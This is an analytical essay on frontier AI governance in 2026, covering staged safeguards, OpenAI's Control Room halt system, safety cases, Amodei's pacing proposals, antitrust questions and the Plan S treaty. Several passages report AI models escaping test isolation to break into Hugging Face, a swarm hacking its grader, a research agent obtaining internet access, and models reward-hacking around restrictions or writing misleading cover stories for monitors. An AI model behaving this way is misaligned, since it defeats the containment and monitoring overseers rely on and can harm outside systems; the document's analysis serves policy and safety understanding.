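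The rating meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, including better isolation for untrusted code, tighter limits on network access and continuous security testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on whether its safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk remains and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

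OpenAI acted before Astra's rating was final. It paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Some of the Astra work met the new standards, but much of the rest stayed paused until engineers had upgraded the systems it ran on. This is a fairly good example of an if-then commitment slowing a company down, although OpenAI was also responding to the security incident in July, when its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

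A model can be rated at different levels for different dangers. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### The stages in use in 2026

Developers also release their most dangerous models in stages. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, only to selected users. Such a release is meant to let software defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same help. OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief. It has programmes for vetted users, Daybreak for cyber defenders and Rosalind for life scientists. A restricted release can prevent a lot of harm if defenders repair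 the weaknesses before another developer offers a similar model to everyone, but much less if they have only found them by then.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets rules for developing a model in three stages, from training to release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table is based on the summary in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development* (2026), a Japanese news report.

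| Stage | Who uses the model, and how | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own training to behave well, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | People and organisations outside the company use it widely | The model's own training to behave well, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

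The protections change because OpenAI knows different things about the model at each stage. During training, it does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies on barriers. Once employees start using the model for ordinary work, it has to lower them, because a model with no access to the company's code cannot help write it. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, so it first tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and whether monitors could tell if it did. Cheating is easier to monitor when the model writes down its plan while reasoning.

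OpenAI gives several reasons for strictly controlling the research stage, even though customers have no access to the models then. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers also sometimes use much larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Finally, training produces far more actions than people can review individually.

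OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that lets the company stop research models. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function, and if Control Room itself fails, the output stops too. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that when a research agent got limited internet access in September, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and people began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Deciding sooner would have shortened that delay far more than speeding up the shutdown system.

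OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. If a company adds protections only after a test finds a dangerous ability, it can continue work when the results are inconclusive. If it needs a convincing argument for safety first, the same results should delay the work. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", partly because new models behave in ways that are hard to predict. The stricter demand for evidence already has some effect. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed further work to reach its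 safety standards.

### Whether safeguards arrive in time

This approach depends on how long safeguards take to build and how quickly models reach the capabilities that require them. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer builds safeguards one after another and each takes nine months, so the third is ready at month 27. If models reach a new capability threshold every twelve months, they reach the third at month 36, nine months after its safeguard is ready. If they reach one every four months, they reach the third at month 12, fifteen months before its safeguard is ready.

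More generally, if each safeguard takes *B* months and thresholds arrive *T* months apart, safeguard number *n* is late by

*n*(*B* − *T*) months.

A negative result means the safeguard is early. With the four-month interval, the first safeguard is five months late, the second ten and the third fifteen. After the first delay, a developer might think it had nearly kept up, even though the delay grows by five months with each threshold.

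The developer could build several safeguards at once. If three teams started together, the third safeguard would be ready at month 9, three months before its threshold, although the first would still be five months late. But the third team would need to know from the start what to build, and Anthropic found this hard to work out several generations ahead. AI might also help build safeguards faster. OpenAI already uses teams of its strongest models to look for holes in its containment. This helps only if AI speeds up safety work about as much as it speeds up the arrival of new thresholds, and nobody knows whether it will. Recursive self-improvement would make the condition much harder to meet, since *T* would shrink with each generation.

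Testing time counts too. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of how much its models help people with biological work, but the results remained ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections seven months after describing them, which suggests that nine months is not an absurd figure for *B*. But this is only one case, and many of the security measures were already in place when Anthropic described them.

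In principle, an if-then commitment deals with a late safeguard, because the developer has promised to wait for it. With the four-month interval, a developer that kept its promise would not move past the third threshold until month 27, while a rival that never waited would pass its sixth at month 24. The careful developer would have to cut its speed by more than half while its rival did not. When thresholds arrive quickly, staged safeguards therefore amount to slowing down, and the same incentives to race apply.

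OpenAI's leaders now propose that companies share the thresholds. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, in a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each limit before going further. No company would lose its place by waiting if every company had to wait. But the proposal does not yet settle where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

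### Objections and replies

A model might cross a threshold without anyone noticing. A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may do more with better prompting or tools. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research.

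Anthropic's response is to add the safeguards when in doubt, as it did for models that had come close to a threshold but had not clearly crossed it. It found the cost of the ASL-3 protections reasonable. This approach works well as long as the safeguards are cheap. But when crossing a threshold would mean very costly safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model falls just short, as Williams and Freund note in describing the old policy. Inconclusive results also do little to persuade rivals or governments to act. Compulsory outside testing, which Amodei now supports, would address the incentive by taking the judgement away from the company, although outside testers would have to use the same imperfect tests.

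Another objection is that a model can do harm before it passes any test for release. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the original 2023 framework, pointed out that a developer who stops on reaching the Critical threshold has already made a critically dangerous model. It suggested stopping earlier, when further development could plausibly lead to such a model. Safety margins like Anthropic's sixfold one are an attempt to do that, and OpenAI now requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI came closer to the commentary's suggestion in August, when it tightened controls on Astra before confirming the rating.

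But the tests can be dangerous. To find out how much damage a model could do, evaluators have to let it try, and may have to remove protections that would hide its full ability. OpenAI says that in the July incident, it was testing its models' full cyber abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. A developer therefore needs strong containment before it knows how capable a model is. If containment fails, monitoring and a quick halt can limit the damage, provided the developer responds before the harm is done.

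The hardest objection to answer is that some releases cannot be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, add safeguards and release it again, but nobody can recall copies of the weights once they have been published or stolen. Even a model that stays on the company's computers can give a user instructions for a weapon, and the user still has them after the model is withdrawn.

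Supporters reply that this is why they want restricted releases, protection against theft and stronger safeguards before general access. These steps do make an irreversible mistake less likely. But supporters cannot count on learning from such a mistake as they would from a coding agent that ignores an instruction, because the first serious failure could be the catastrophe itself. Safeguards against a danger like an engineered pandemic have to work the first time, so the lessons have to come from tests, smaller incidents and near misses.

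## The case for slowing down together

Supporters of pacing accept most of the case for staged safeguards, but they doubt that developers can finish the safeguards in time if the race continues at full speed, especially against dangers they would have only one chance to prevent. They want developers to slow the arrival of new capabilities together, so that none falls behind by being careful. Amodei set out this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, and proposed a law based on it in a second part on November 30.

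### Why Amodei changed his mind

Activists and researchers called for a pause in AI development as early as 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any serious degree. He writes that using them to study the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers can study them to learn how to build safer ones.

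Two things persuaded him that developers also needed to slow down. The first was that progress had sped up since the summer, as AI did more of the work of building its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later supported this point when it found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

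The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By Amodei's account, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is based on one serious incident, but milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, make that incident harder to dismiss as one developer's mistake.

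### Who agreed, and to what

In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a pause, on condition that several leading developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It also wanted a credible way for the companies to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down".

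In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, since every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate. Developers in an assurance game need this knowledge because each is careful only if it expects the others to be. But even a senior employee's signature does not commit the employer.

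Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other industry leaders expressed support for Amodei's essay on September 12. About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening, Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work.

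Altman was the most specific of the three. He promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and he welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements. Hassabis had already called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). None of the September 12 posts named a speed or a date, so the companies could all endorse pacing and still disagree about how much to slow down.

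The leaders had other reasons to agree. Members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that embracing safety in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and that Anthropic is also a major customer for Musk's data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise people would know the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. That dare is a reasonable test, because a company that only wanted rules to hold back its rivals would not accept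 much delay itself.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay proposes five elements for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose any serious incident it causes. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public release, under a set procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

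The law would also require embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. They would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that they work as described. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. That is a good objection to evaluators whom a company invites in, and a reason to require them by law, as Amodei now proposes.

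The last two elements are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing itself. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The government would enforce this if-then commitment on every developer at once. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computation that developers spend on AI research. A regulator could enforce such a cap without deciding whether a safety argument is good enough. Lifland thinks such decisions would be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature.

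Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules in most of these areas, or shield companies that comply with it from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees on both points but criticises the strategy behind Amodei's essay. Amodei still believes in a race to the top. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. Mowshowitz likes this tactic but points out that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and so pushes others to do the same. He considers even the industry's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

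Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can start a race to the top without being in the lead, though less effectively. This weakens one of the main reasons for a careful developer to keep up with the fastest ones. If Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, it would lose less by slowing down than its strategy suggests.

### How the speed limit would work

Developers have used AI for years to help build better AI, for example to filter training data or run calculations on their chips more efficiently. Amodei does not object to that. He thinks it would be dangerous for a company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Models cannot do this yet but may soon be able to.

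Amodei proposes a waiting period after a developer trains a model with significantly greater capabilities. For 60 to 90 days, the developer could not use that model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. As he words it, the rule applies only to capabilities research, so the developer could use the model for safety research immediately. In practice, the two kinds of research overlap. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code helps with both.

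*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. In the self-improvement loop described earlier, the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because every new model doubles the speed of research. If developers have to wait two months before using each new model, they spend those months working with the previous one, at half the speed the new one would allow. They lose one month of progress each time, so the next three generations take 7, 4 and 2.5 months instead of 6, 3 and 1.5.

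The wait also limits how fast the loop can run later. A model finished during a two-month period cannot speed up research in that period, and only so many new models can appear in that time. But the next period starts with better models, so progress can still become very fast.

Lifland estimated the delay with the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of AI progress, as did Gould and Bostock. For the longer wait, Lifland's figures cover 60 to 90 days, while Gould and Bostock's are for 60 days.

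| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60- or 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same underlying model, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland describes them as the middle of a wide range of outcomes. His figures for the longer wait assume that developers apply that wait to every small improvement from January 2027.

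These delays fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock explain that research during the wait continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The wait also wouldn't give developers enough time to build their safeguards. In the earlier example with a new capability threshold every four months, the third safeguard was fifteen months late. Even if the wait added its full length to the time between thresholds, a 90-day wait would cut that delay only to six months, and a 14-day wait to about thirteen and a half. Waits of this length would help, but developers would still need to build safeguards faster or wait longer.

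### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait for itself. Under the commitment, which Häggström quotes, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls the commitment a "first small step" and an experiment, and says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

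Anthropic is the company that most publicly supports a speed limit, but on its own it was willing to accept less than a quarter of the minimum wait it recommended for everyone. There is a good argument for choosing a shorter wait when acting alone, because a law would delay Anthropic's rivals too, whereas a voluntary wait lets them gain on it. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with competitors. Anthropic had listed its shares that same month. Its choice is therefore some evidence that unilateral caution puts a company at a disadvantage.

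Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. In the meantime, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

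Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Capabilities research continued during the delay, so the company can start the training run with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay may have been more useful for giving the company time to work on security. The number of repairs suggests that much needed fixing, but it does not show how serious the problems were or how many the company would have fixed anyway.

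Lifland's more basic disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to keep superintelligent AI aligned with human aims. If that takes many years, Amodei's plan for the United States would not provide enough time even if it succeeded, because the American lead over China is much shorter. An effective slowdown would then probably require an agreement with China.

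### A ladder of agreements between countries

Amodei has proposed several levels of international agreement. In ABC News's summary, the most feasible would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses" of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users make them. A harder agreement would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

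The order makes sense because each step would require governments to give up more than the last. The United States and China both have good reasons to keep pandemic weapons away from terrorists, and neither needs to slow its AI research to do so. Shared testing would be harder to accept, because a test that shows whether a model can attack computer networks also reveals something about the country's cyber capabilities. A speed limit would restrict the research that each country hopes will put it ahead, and other countries could not easily check compliance because the research takes place inside company buildings.

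Addressing the danger that most concerns Amodei therefore requires the agreement he thinks is hardest to get. A ban on biological weapons assistance would not directly address a self-improvement loop. It might still help negotiators and technical experts learn to work together, but the two governments could stop there and leave the main problem unsolved.

### Whether rival companies may agree to slow down

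Competition law complicates even agreements within one country. American antitrust law lets each company slow down on its own, but it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among the main AI developers to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely through their public statements on September 12, and that slower progress would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). To win, they would have to show that the statements amounted to an agreement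 and not just similar opinions. The endorsements were vague, which may help the companies. A firm commitment to a common timetable would be more useful for safety but easier to attack in court.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Companies nevertheless went on to ask Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC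 Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Others think the companies can do much of their joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already offers several ways to cooperate on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose their own structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

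Whether an agreement would break antitrust law probably depends on what the companies agree to. Setting release dates or a common waiting period would restrict their products, however good their reasons, while sharing methods for testing models or warning each other about incidents would not. A law that imposed the wait would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the government and not its competitors. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to a private pact than to Amodei's proposed speed limit. An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026),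 they have nobody to ask for one.

### What slowing down would cost

Drawing on the example of Cold War missile caps, Amodei argues that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. Whether he is right depends on whether the other side slows down too and what a country hopes to do with its lead.

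Suppose first that both countries adopt the two-month wait, and that the United States is three months ahead of China in the earlier example of self-improvement. Without the wait, the United States finishes its fifth model after about 23 months, when China has finished only its second. With the wait, the United States finishes its fifth model after 27 months, when China has finished its third. The United States is still ahead, but by two models instead of three. Amodei's claim therefore holds reasonably well for a country that wants to stay ahead and avoid a catastrophe, but not for one that wants to get so far ahead that its rival can no longer respond, because without the wait the loop would have given it a larger lead. For the same reason, the country in second place may find a speed limit more attractive than the leader does.

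The downside is much easier to see if only the United States slows down. Amodei writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have, because Chinese projects would pull ahead once that lead was gone. If a 60-day wait delayed American developers by 126 days, it would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead and all of a three-month one. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances, since those would arrive later too. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls to lengthen the lead. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Their view is plausible for a wait of a few weeks or months, but not for the years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

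Some people support pacing because they want more progress. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) sums up this position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if accidents cause longer delays than precautions do. The Hugging Face incident contributed to OpenAI's training pauses in August, and a worse accident might win enough votes for a ban like the one Sanders wants. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggested in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the industry could judge itself as airlines do, by whether they run on time and avoid crashes.

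For someone who cares only about speed, a precaution has to save more time than it takes. Suppose a serious accident would stop frontier development for two years. A four-month delay would break even on time if it reduced the chance of such an accident by about 17 percentage points, since four months is one-sixth of two years. Anyone who also counts the harm from the accident would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

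## The cases for stopping and for pressing on

Pacing has critics on both sides. Lifland welcomes Amodei's proposals as a first step, but he thinks the United States should pause AI research now and seek an agreement with China. The Trump administration and several technology executives want developers to press on, arguing that an American slowdown would let China take the lead and that companies can manage safety themselves.

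### A pause first, then a treaty

Lifland wants a treaty because he thinks "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small, and America's lead over China is far shorter than that. His main goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that threatens human existence until researchers are highly confident that they know how to build it safely.

Lifland would begin with a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal, for which he names two designs, Plan A and Plan S. Developers would resume work only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence. Even then, they would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down. Lifland calls this fallback Plan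 B.

The opening pause would use up some of the lead that Plan B needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If talks took four months and then failed, American developers would resume with a lead of about two months. Lifland's plan is therefore a gamble that China will take an American offer more seriously once American research has stopped.

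### What Plan S would ban

Plan S is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets training limits well below the scale of current frontier models.

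| Activity | Rule under Plan S |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Training a new model with fewer than 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Keeping computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one cluster | Allowed only at monitored sites |
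| Research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Ban |

Plan S's upper limit on computation is one-hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

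The chip limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about ten weeks to reach 10²³, the draft's limit for further training of an older model. Real training is slower, and large models may not fit in the memory of so few chips, but the limit on further training still leaves a much smaller margin.

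Scher and colleagues call a ban on research "normally a bad idea", but they think the other limits would fail without it. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Methods could also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, produced roughly two years' worth of such progress at once.

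The United States and China would run the treaty through a council, on which each would have a veto. The council's technical staff could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore block a lower limit that new research had made necessary. If a government broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI project by other means.

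The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. They therefore suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase trust and transparency.

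A more immediate problem is that they designed the plan for weaker models. They wrote that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, or one that can substantially automate AI research, because afterwards governments would need to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so the draft may already need the more intrusive controls it was meant to avoid.

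### The driver in the fog

Häggström's argument for stopping does not rely on a forecast of how long safety research will take. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h, knowing that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. He wrote that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to about 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day wait, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

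Slowing down helps if developers can recognise danger in time to stop. But if they can recognise a dangerous model only after they have built it, going more slowly just postpones the accident. Häggström supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days if no progress happened during them. He thinks even six generations may be a gross overestimate.

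The comparison is less convincing if visibility improves along the way, as Amodei thinks it does when researchers study current models. It also ignores competition, since a company that stops, unlike a driver who stops, can still be harmed by what its rivals build. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

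A company could also make its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a developer that stops its research on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to stop. This limits what the company can lose, and in an assurance game it might give rivals the evidence they need to be careful too. Irving warns, though, that a promise to pause only if others do is not necessarily easier to obtain than a pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had met the condition, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

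### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some employees at leading AI companies think the danger may be near. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Part of the debate is whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

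Mills's sources describe two technical problems. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at winning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which would weaken any monitoring that relies on written reasoning. One researcher told her that if developers make models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

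Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some employees have spoken openly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." The July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, now has 1,386 signatures, although it does not call for a halt.

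OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This is a good argument against reserving the strongest models for staff, but it also supports the case for stopping, because refusing to release a model is not enough if it is dangerous inside the company.

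### Why Amodei rejects a stop

Amodei thinks stopping AI development would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The harm of delay is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it.

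The value of a halt depends heavily on how much danger it would remove. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose that a halt would remove this entire risk to the world's 8 billion people, and that AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. The halt would save about 800 million lives on average, but each year of delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. It would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than about 27 years. If it reduced the risk by only one percentage point, that limit would fall to less than three years. This estimate counts only people alive today, and its figure for lives saved by AI is a guess. Even so, the benefits of AI alone do not rule out a long halt.

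Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is strongest as an argument against an American halt that China ignores, but Plan S would bind China too. Scher and colleagues add that without a halt, a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and between one and ten people might control it. They consider this a greater threat to freedom than a treaty. The remaining objection is that China might refuse or cheat, and then the treaty would not provide the years it is meant to provide.

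The case for a long halt depends on the belief that researchers cannot learn to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in the year or two that pacing might provide. If they can, even a treaty that worked would be hard to justify, because the extra years would have large drawbacks and add little safety.

### The argument that slowing down hands China the lead

Trump refuses to give up America's advantage over China, and Beijing has accused the Americans of "hypocritical Cold War tactics", according to the Hebrew-language *Silicon Valley wants to rein in AI* (Kahan, 2026). The administration argues that the most advanced AI will bring economic and military power, and that China will not slow down just because America does. An American slowdown would then leave the world with equally dangerous technology, but under a rival government's control.

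How quickly America would lose its lead depends on how much it slows. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, America starts *L* months ahead, and it slows to a fraction *f* of its former speed, China draws level after

*L*/(1 − *f*) months.

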